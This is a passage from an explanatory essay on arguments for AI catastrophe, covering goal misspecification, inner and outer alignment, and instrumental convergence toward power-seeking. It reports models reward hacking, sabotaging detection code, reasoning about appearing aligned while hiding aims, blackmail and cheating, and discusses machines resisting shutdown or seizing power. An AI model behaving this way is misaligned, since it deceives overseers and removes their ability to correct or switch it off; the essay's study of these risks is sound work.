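An agent that judges the future by its present goal will press the button. An agent that judges it by its later goals has no reason to press the button, but does have a reason to give itself goals that are extremely easy to achieve. Southan denied that the paper's argument depends on agents ignoring their present goal when they evaluate the future. Southan claims only that instrumental rationality permits an agent to abandon a goal, and does not predict that AI systems will do so.

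The critic seems right about anyone whose wish for the wall to be blue doesn't depend on continuing to have that wish. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument doesn't help Müller and Cannon much, because a machine that can drop any goal without being irrational can drop concern for people as easily as the goal of making paperclips.

A machine could reflect on its final goal, but to find a better one it would need either other goals that favour people or an objective morality that could motivate it. Müller and Cannon show that people sometimes revise their goals, but not that a superintelligence would have what it needed to revise its own for the better. Their objection therefore needs either the moral realism they leave in the background or some success in training machines to care about people.

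### The argument without the word

Defenders can also avoid the charge of changing meanings by leaving out the word "intelligence". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* comes close to this when it describes a system that is "very good at means-ends reasoning". The first premise would then be that people may build a system skilled enough at planning, across the whole world, to overpower them, and the second that such skill could go with almost any final goal. "Skill at planning" means the same in both. Critics could still object to a premise, either by denying that anyone will build so broad a planner or by arguing that skill on that scale would bring good goals with it.

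The first premise could also be weaker. One reader pointed out that most people who worry about superintelligence think only that it *could* be out of human control, not that it definitely would be. The authors replied that they had meant "definitely" and that the argument might need a different form if the premise were weakened.

If Müller and Cannon are right that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, it is invalid, but its conclusion may still be true. Defenders could no longer use the orthogonality thesis as a premise about general intelligence, but they could still point to the difficulty of specifying goals. Müller and Cannon conclude that there is no sound argument "as yet", and say that they may have made a mistake or overlooked a better argument.

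Müller and Cannon also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do "very significant damage" if people designed or used it badly, and that this might amount to a catastrophic risk, but they don't attribute that risk to superintelligence. People who use such a system badly can supply the wider view themselves by choosing the target and telling the machine what to do. The concession about bad design is harder to reconcile with the foot soldier example. A badly designed machine that caused a catastrophe through its own planning would probably have to see well beyond its assigned task, and Müller and Cannon take that ability as a sign of general intelligence.

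Müller and Cannon allow that there may be a continuum from machines that only solve the problem in front of them to machines that can consider any goal. A machine between these extremes might understand enough of the world to plan against people without questioning the purpose of its plans. They doubt that any one notion of intelligence fits this description, but they give little reason to think such a machine impossible, apart from the claim that the dividing line looks arbitrary.

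In the later paper *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon argues that definitions of intelligence as problem-solving leave out the ability to define the problem. A machine that can only solve problems might solve climate change by getting rid of humanity. Cannon proposes making AI more like people, including in how it depends on a body and its surroundings, so that the same things would seem relevant to it as to people. Such an AI would lose some of the advantages of being different. If designers have to build in a human sense of what matters, then skill at solving problems does not supply it, and Cannon and Bostrom nearly agree on that point.

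## Whether a capable machine would misunderstand or ignore what people want

If skill at solving problems doesn't give a machine a human sense of what matters, its designers have to supply one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the difficulty to the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, quotes Russell on a robot that pursues its objective brilliantly "to the destruction of mankind" because the objective is wrong. In the institute's own example, a household robot cooks the cat because its owner asked for a high-protein dinner but forgot to buy meat.

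### Getting exactly what you ask for

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for Go, where only winning matters. He sees very little chance that anyone could completely and correctly state everything people care about in the real world.

Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) gives a mathematical reason to worry about what a machine's objective leaves out. If a system controls many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

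Suppose a town has 100 units of land to divide between factories and farms, and the residents' welfare is the factory land multiplied by the farmland. An even split gives 50 × 50, or 2,500. The town then tells a machine to increase factory land and forgets to mention farms.

| What the machine can manage | Factories | Farms | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| A small change | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
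| A large change | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Whatever it wants | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction is equally bad in every row. A weak machine reduces the town's welfare by 4 per cent, which the residents might not notice, while an unstoppable one leaves them with nothing. Experience with weak machines could therefore make a faulty objective look acceptable.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a well-known story by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about how hard it is to repair such an objective. A man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The device doesn't understand English, so he asks it to maximise his mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding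 exceptions, but he would have to foresee every bad way of reaching the outcome he asked for. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality".

A human rescuer would not need such a list, because they would know what the man meant. Many critics of the argument for AI risk say the same of a superintelligence.

### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made this objection in a debate with Russell, which CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* announced in February 2021. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean by incomplete instructions, and that a machine that didn't would not deserve to be called truly intelligent. Steven Pinker has made a similar objection. In June 2023, Mitchell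 and Yann LeCun of Meta debated Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio live in Toronto, opposing the motion that AI research poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). One person who discussed that debate online remembered Mitchell saying there, too, that a truly intelligent machine would know what people want.

Mitchell is surely right that a superintelligence would understand what people want. Working out what somebody means is a cognitive task most adults do well, so a superintelligence should find it easy. A machine that couldn't do it would also struggle to deceive people or predict how they would try to stop it.

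*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) develops the objection at length. The title refers to a scenario in which a superintelligence told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. In a similar scenario from MIRI, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this as the way to universal happiness. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it reaches the same conclusion.

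Loosemore thinks these scenarios depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that the machine can't consider that its reasoning may be wrong once it has reached a conclusion. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities are uncertain and it sometimes has to cut its calculations short. Its programmers could tell it that the drip plan shows exactly this kind of error. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore considers this a contradiction so severe that the machine would probably redesign itself to remove it.

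A reply to Loosemore, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, points out that the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario has no such certainty. It listens to the protests and understands that the programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it has no goal of doing what they want. Loosemore treats the drip plan as a bad inference, but if the machine's goal is to produce a particular state in people's brains, the plan may follow from accurate beliefs about how to do it. The programmers made the mistake, and knowing about it doesn't give the machine a reason to correct it.

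Loosemore has a better argument about a machine that has to check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had suggested that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it would do that before checking with them, when it was instructed to check first. It might if its goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, since rewiring them is one way to achieve that. But if it has a firm rule never to act without their permission, it can't rewire them without breaking the rule. With such a rule, the designers wouldn't need to list everything people value, though they would still have to say what counts as permission and get the machine to follow the rule.

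Loosemore also objects to these scenarios' assumption that the machine would reason with explicit logical statements and have a single explicit goal. He noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of that kind, while about seven billion of another kind, people, already existed. In their brains, huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints. He expected a machine that worked like this to have goals that took account of context and didn't depend on one sentence.

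That was a good prediction about design. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and no programmer writes their goals as a line of code. But a goal spread across a network can still be a bad one. Some of the seven billion people Loosemore cites as examples would be dangerous if they were superintelligent.

In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala partly agreed with Loosemore. Sotala thought the scenarios were useful mainly for people new to the subject, who often suggest that a machine could simply follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics or make everyone happy. AI researchers, he thought, should already know that happiness is a complicated concept, because concepts in general are.

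### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Bensinger imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfill his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence would not be too stupid to understand him or too weak to do what he asked, and nobody made this one hate him. The remaining possibility is that it understood the request but was pursuing something else.

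Bensinger argues that programmers could not simply tell the machine to make paperclips "in the way that I mean", because they have to build it before it is superintelligent. They would start with a much simpler "seed" that might not understand the instruction and would later improve itself. They would still have to write code that made the seed care about their real meaning, which is the problem they had hoped to avoid. Once superintelligent, the machine could tell them what code they should have written, but by then it would be pursuing the goal they had actually given it.

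This argument's claim about timing has held up poorly. Developers now train language models on human writing before training them to behave as the developers want, so by the second stage a model already understands a great deal about what people mean. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. But the distinction between knowing what people want and wanting it too doesn't depend on which training comes first.

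### Stating, understanding and adopting a goal

Giving a machine a goal involves three steps. First, people *state* the goal in words, in code or through training rewards. Second, the machine *understands* what they meant. Third, it *adopts* that goal as the one it pursues. The failure in the paperclip story could occur at any of these steps.

| Step | How it fails | What happens at the paperclip factory |
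|---|---|---|
| Stating | The instruction leaves out things people care about | The owner says "as many as possible" and the machine pursues those words |
| Understanding | The machine is wrong about what people meant | The machine thinks the owner would be pleased to see the planet covered in paperclips |
| Adopting | The machine pursues something else | The machine knows that the owner wants a modest profit, but it wants paperclips |

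MIRI uses "outer alignment" mainly for the problem of stating the goal, and "inner alignment" for the problem of getting the machine to adopt it. It has no separate term for getting the machine to understand what people want, since it expects a superintelligence to understand that.

If the programmers in the story asked for paperclips, the story is about a machine that faithfully adopts a goal its makers stated carelessly. Mitchell's objection has some force here, because a machine that aims to do what its owner means, and is good at working out what that is, will not destroy the world over a careless phrase. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, explains why MIRI didn't expect a machine to have that aim automatically. He argues that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might be a poor match for what people intended.

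In the other version, the machine ends up wanting to make paperclips even though nobody asks for huge numbers of them. Suppose developers reward a machine whenever its factory fills customers' orders. Throughout training, it fills orders by making paperclips, so either goal would earn the same rewards, and the machine happens to end up wanting paperclips. Nobody notices until it can make them without any customers. Better instructions would not help, because the machine never adopted the goal behind the instructions it already had.

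Yudkowsky and Soares now mostly defend this second kind of story. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that a mature AI's preferences would be complicated, practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). An objection about misunderstood instructions does not address that prediction.

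Russell's own proposal, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, also shows why the steps need separating. He suggests that designers stop trying to state the whole objective and instead build a machine whose only purpose is to realise human values. The machine would start out uncertain what those values were and learn about them from people's choices. Russell and his colleagues have shown mathematically that in simple cases such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

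For example, a household robot might have to decide whether to throw away a pile of papers. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them away would be worth 10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that she needs them, in which case it would be worth −20.

Throwing them away: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Letting her stop it if she needs them: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

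The robot does better by its own standard if it leaves her in charge. In general, where U is the value of an action to the owner and she always judges it correctly,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value if she decides, and the right side is the highest expected value the robot can get by deciding alone. The two are equal if the robot is already certain whether U is positive or negative. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a sufficiently confident robot may do better by ignoring her. For example, at 99 per cent confidence, throwing the papers away is worth 9.7, while leaving the choice to an owner who wrongly stops it one time in twenty is worth about 9.4.

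The design lets people state a goal in less detail and relies on the machine to work out the rest. But it assumes that the machine already aims to realise human values. If training instead produced a robot whose goal was to clear floors, being uncertain about what its owner wanted would give it no reason to obey her.

### Do language models refute the old warnings?

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, usually did what users meant when they gave it imperfect instructions. That October, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI more optimistic.

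Barnett said that MIRI had expected trouble with value identification, not that it had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Value identification means building something people could use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. This takes more than a machine that understands human values, since the machine might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 would answer questions about right and wrong, and its answers were about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett expected people would soon be able to ask a model like this about any outcome and use the answers as an adequate statement of human values. He left open how to get an AI to care about that statement.

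Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares about the film *Fantasia* as evidence of what MIRI used to think. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks.

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The complexity of human values mattered, he said, because developers would have to get all of it into the machine's *preferences*, which he had always considered much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In May 2024 he added a note to the story of the burning building, saying that the story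 was about how complex human values are and didn't imply that a superintelligence would fail to understand them.

Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was answering a claim he hadn't made. The historical record partly supports each of them. A 2017 MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, and proposed that machines learn values from data. That fits Barnett's account of what MIRI found difficult. But the same agenda warned that a machine clever enough to work out the intended goals would still have to be built to pursue them.

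Whether GPT-4 makes the problem easier matters more than what people believed in 2017. One commenter pointed out that a short program could also telephone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others replied that the comparison was unfair because a stranger would be slower than the AI and would lack most of the context. A language model's understanding can also be part of the same system that makes the decisions, so developers might be able to direct the system towards concepts it already has.

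Yudkowsky's older example of a smiling-face detector raises a more serious difficulty for Barnett's proposal. He imagined training a neural network to recognise happy faces and then letting a superintelligence maximise whatever the network recognised. The network might be right about every ordinary photograph and still give its highest score to a microscopic smiley face, in which case the superintelligence would fill the galaxy with those. A language model is a much better judge of outcomes than this network. But even a model that does as well as an average person on familiar questions may make mistakes on very strange ones, and a machine searching for the highest possible score would tend to find those mistakes. For Barnett's proposal, using the model only to check plans made for other purposes is therefore much safer than having a powerful system optimise for the model's approval.

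Barnett and MIRI's writers also disagree about what "human values" means. GPT-4 can report what people say they value when asked. MIRI's writers have sometimes used the term for what people would want if they knew much more and had reflected much longer, which no one can look up. Barnett thinks this sets the standard too high. He points out that Yudkowsky himself has described the minimum as an AI that almost certainly doesn't kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's story was about the ordinary judgements of a man who wants his mother back alive.

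A year later, Barnett restated his main point more simply. He wrote that around 2015, many people on the online forum LessWrong had expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would pursue rigidly and to extremes. Current language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend, and he considered the older worry a misguided description of them.

Barnett is right on that point, but how much it lowers the risk depends on where bad goals would come from. In the earlier example, the chance of bad goals was 0.4 and the total chance of catastrophe was 0.13. Suppose four-fifths of the bad-goal cases come from badly stated goals and the rest from machines that don't adopt the goals people give them. If language models solve the problem of stating goals, the chance of bad goals falls to 0.08 and the total to 0.066. If only a fifth of the cases come from badly stated goals,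 the total falls only to 0.114. Soares has long held that most of the difficulty is in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, so he could accept Barnett's whole argument and remain nearly as worried.

### Whether training instils the goal

Bensinger and others at MIRI expect machines to adopt the wrong goals even if they understand people well. They argue that improving a machine's general abilities would correct its beliefs without correcting its goals. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, and those failures will push it towards better beliefs, but a machine that doesn't value human welfare needn't be any worse at chemistry.

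Critics answer that developers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad predictions. If half of a model's training examples reward decent behaviour, training penalises bad behaviour as much as factual errors. Defenders of the warning reply that training acts on what the model does. A model with an unrelated goal might behave well until training ends because that best serves its goal, and during training it would earn the same rewards as a model that cared about people. The argument therefore depends on which of these models training is more likely to produce.

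Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his colleagues at the AI company Mechanize. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and offer almost no evidence from real models. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its motives, because its makers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody believes it without specific evidence.

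The comparison leaves out that co-workers have the same kind of brain as everyone else, and that we have long experience of how people who share cookies behave. We know much less about how a friendly manner relates to motives in a language model. Even so, years of mostly good behaviour are some evidence. A theory that would have predicted frequent betrayal should lose credibility when it doesn't happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat misbehaviour as strong evidence for their theory while giving good behaviour almost no weight.

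The book's online appendix lists misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues find all of them distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They may well be right, but a superintelligence that blackmailed people for human-like reasons would still be dangerous.

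The two sides also disagree about whether evolution is a good guide to how AI training will turn out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, and that a trained AI's motives will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that "you do get what you train for." They argue that evolution could shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what an organism learns during its lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every connection directly, so they think it is more like human learning. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably come to think so too.

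This is a good reason to doubt the analogy with evolution, but the child is also a favourable case, because children's brains evolved to learn from other people. Even so, some children grow up to reject what they were taught.

### How human must the goals be?

In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joseph Carlsmith agrees that alien motives would be a problem in a superintelligence that reshaped the world according to its own long-term goals. Even human-like motives might be a problem there if they had minor flaws. But he thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions in safe ways. Such a system's most important motivation is to refuse opportunities to go rogue, and small errors in its other values matter much less.

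Carlsmith's proposal would reduce how much of human morality an AI has to adopt. Yudkowsky's device needed all of it because the device would use any means to reach its outcome. An AI that reliably refused to deceive people or take power from them could be wrong about art, or about how much a chimpanzee's life is worth, without putting humanity at risk.

The AI's refusals would not have to come from human-like motives either. Carlsmith compares an AI with alien motives to image-recognition models, which process pictures differently from people but can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. He thinks such motives might also prove adequate.

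"Reliable enough" would have to mean something very demanding, though. Suppose an AI refuses 99.99 per cent of its opportunities to seize power and has 10,000 of them. If each refusal is independent of the others, the chance that it takes at least one is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

In reality the refusals would not be independent. An AI that had firmly adopted the rule might refuse every time, while one that had only learned to refuse in familiar situations might fail in the first unfamiliar one. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work, but shares their alarm at having to try. If developers have to rely on such AIs, he wants them to move quickly to a different approach.

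### Experiments on adoption

Ordinary conversation with a chatbot is a poor way to test whether it has adopted its makers' goals, because a model that has only learned to sound as if it has will mostly say the same things. Researchers learn more by changing a model's training and then seeing how it behaves in situations the training didn't cover.

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment of this kind, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. It studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward was for. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the test software records a pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks where these tricks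 worked.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also became worse in ways that nobody had trained. When they asked it to help with a safety research project, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding its real aims. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent.

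The developers in the experiment wanted working programs but rewarded the model for passing tests, so the reward misstated their goal. The model had read that tricks for passing tests without writing working programs were cheating, so the problem was not a lack of understanding. The main result is that the model adopted a broad tendency to deceive and sabotage, well beyond what was rewarded.

That result counts against the simple claim that you get what you train for. But it also suggests that the model failed in recognisably human ways, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being a bad character, and the instruction broke that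 association.

Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, although the training had been about other people's choices. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

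The researchers also tried training the model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test scores improved, but it did no better on separate audits. This comparison is a test of adoption because both kinds of training improved test scores, but only the other kind carried over to different situations. The test scores alone would have made the two look equally effective.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether AI could find better training methods. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

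This is also evidence about adoption, but only for goals that people have already stated, because somebody had to describe each failure precisely enough to measure it before the agents could work on it. Their success is encouraging for known faults, but they could not have worked on a goal that nobody suspected, like the order-filling machine's preference for paperclips. A measurement can also show that a model has stopped lying in the tests without showing why.

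Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging overall judgement in December 2026, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was summarising experience rather than reporting an experiment, so he gave no test scores, but his judgement concerns adoption directly. It is compatible with the success of *Teaching Claude Why*, since some kinds of training can carry over well even if most don't.

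These results don't show which goals a superintelligence would adopt, because they come from models whose mistakes researchers could still find and correct. A more capable model might understand its instructions better, but it might also be better at recognising a test. The most direct check would be to read a model's goals from its internal activity instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Lindsey's team has had some success translating that activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

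## Whether most goals would lead a superintelligence to seek power

Training could leave a superintelligence with a goal that nobody chose, so it matters how many of the possible goals would be dangerous. Showing that no machine would want paperclips rules out only one goal, which achieves little if nearly every other goal would also give the machine a reason to take power from people. But if only unusual goals would do so, most training failures would produce useless or irritating machines, and far fewer would produce deadly ones.

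In the earlier worked example, the chance of catastrophe with bad goals was 0.5. Suppose that figure is the product of a 0.8 chance that a bad goal leads the machine to seek power over people and a 0.625 chance that this ends in catastrophe. If a critic shows that only a fifth of bad goals lead to power-seeking, the chance of catastrophe with bad goals falls to 0.125, and the total chance of catastrophe falls from 0.13 to 0.055.

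### Power as a means

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they would be present unless something specifically counteracted them. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals is nearly the same but adds better technology. Later writers often group all of these under "power", because survival, resources and knowledge all help an agent get what it wants.

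Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. Although nobody programmed it to preserve itself, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

Yann LeCun thinks these fears project human psychology onto machines. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), quotes him as saying there is "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" or jealousy unless people build them in. Steven Pinker similarly complains that stories of AI takeover attribute an "alpha-male psychology" to intelligence itself. People may want to dominate one another because evolution favoured ancestors who did, whereas machines have no such ancestors.

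LeCun's objection separates intelligence from goals, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does. Bostrom concludes that a very intelligent machine need not be kind, LeCun concludes that it need not be domineering, and both can be right. A critic who relies on this separation can't easily also claim that intelligence alone would make the machine good.

Russell replies that a machine would try to survive anyway, as a subgoal of whatever objective people gave it. The coffee robot has a reason to resist being switched off even without the instinct LeCun describes. But Russell goes too far in saying that this holds for any objective, since a machine whose only goal was to destroy itself would have no reason to survive. The claim is more plausible for most goals than for all of them, but defending that version requires a way to count goals.

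### One end state or three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They proved that, in many such environments, most ways of assigning the rewards make it best for the agent to keep its options open.

Suppose a robot has to press one of two buttons. The left button switches it off for good. The right button opens a corridor to three rooms, and the robot can pick any one and stay there for good. Nobody knows what the robot values, so let the value of each of the four end states be an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the one the robot values most, so the left button is best with probability 1/4 and the right button with probability 3/4.

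With n rooms, the probability that the right button is best is

n / (n + 1)

so with 99 rooms it is 99 per cent. None of these robots has a survival instinct, and a few of them would happily switch themselves off. The rest press the right button because something they want more happens to be in one of the rooms.

Turner and colleagues prove their result without random draws, by taking any set of rewards and considering every way of shuffling them among the states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the robot's four end states. The 4 falls on the off state in 6 of them and on one of the rooms in the other 18. The researchers apply similar reasoning to Pac-Man, where a ghost can end the game at once but a surviving player can reach thousands of different final positions. Staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated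 to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues' result covers agents that always choose optimally in a finite environment. They note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and say nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random.

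Small changes to the example show how much the result depends on these assumptions. Values in the table are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 unless noted otherwise.

| What the robot is like | Chance that the right button is best |
|---|---|
| It values all four end states independently | 75% |
| It sees no difference between the three rooms | 50% |
| Pressing the right button costs it 0.25 | 50% |
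| Pressing the right button costs it 0.5 | 27% |
| Training has set the value of being off at 0.9 | 27% |
| Training has set the value of being off at 0.9, and there are 99 rooms | over 99.9% |

Developers don't draw a system's values at random, and the fifth row shows that even imperfect training can reverse the result. The last row is more worrying, because a superintelligence would have an enormous number of options. If training had left its values for most of them to chance, it would almost certainly prefer one of them to being switched off. Training could prevent this by making the machine value obedience above everything else. Training could also change how the machine values many outcomes at once. For instance, a machine that had firmly learned to dislike deceiving people would place less value on every outcome it could reach only by deception.

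### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that power would be useful to many agents to the claim that many agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity.

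Thorstad, for example, would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) similarly argues that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people don't try to become one because it would take too much of their time and they would probably fail. The third and fourth rows of the table show how such drawbacks affect the robot.

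Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries. A country may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

In these examples, concern for others is much of the reason people hold back. Someone who cared only about money would need another reason not to rob a bank, such as the police. So this objection is partly about the machine's goals, because it works only for a machine that has absorbed some human values. Even then, a little concern for people may not be enough. Thorstad describes a kind of misalignment called *rapid swamping*, in which a machine cares about people but could gain so much of something else it wants that the gain outweighs its concern. For example, a machine that counted the loss of human control as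 minus a thousand and each new factory as plus one would take over the world if that let it build two thousand factories.

Thorstad replies that nobody has shown that training would produce errors this large. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned by most definitions, but it wouldn't put anyone in danger. The known examples of badly learned goals mostly involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests.

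Thorstad also questions whether counting possible goals can show anything about the goals a machine will have. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to rearrange the values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to become a criminal.

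This is a good objection to treating every shuffle as equally likely. But parents, teachers and a human brain shaped the values of the person in the example, and the comparison assumes that training shapes a machine's values at least as much. If training shapes only the behaviour that developers can test, the machine's values for other situations may be much closer to random.

In another example, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the machine can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has a thousand end states and the outside world has three, the same counting argument implies that nearly every machine would choose Dreamland. Designers could then make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. The obvious reply is that a clever machine would see that Dreamland's states are much the same. Thorstad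 is sympathetic to this reply, but it relies on assumptions about what the machine cares about rather than on counting states.

Defenders can reasonably assume that a machine free to act in the world could bring about many more things that somebody might want than one that could only count sheep. This seems true of most goals that concern the outside world. The mathematics doesn't establish it, though, since the number of states in a model depends on how finely its author divides them.

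The word "promote" raises a similar problem. Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that survival and resources promote an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin argues that such arguments need an account of what promoting a goal is, and doubts that the existing accounts can support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous. On a probabilistic account, for example, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely relative to some baseline, so the result depends on which baseline is used. Resisting may help the coffee robot compared with being switched off, but not compared with politely asking to finish the errand.

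### If the goals really were random

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, Sia, has randomly selected desires, and asks whether being rational would make her more likely to choose some actions than others. If she makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are.

With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. The measure of this is

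‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of outcome W if Sia chooses action A. An action with a certain outcome scores 1, and a coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71. Sia's value for the coin toss is the average of two independent values, so it is more likely to be middling and less likely to be the highest or lowest of her options. The bias need not be large. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, their chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

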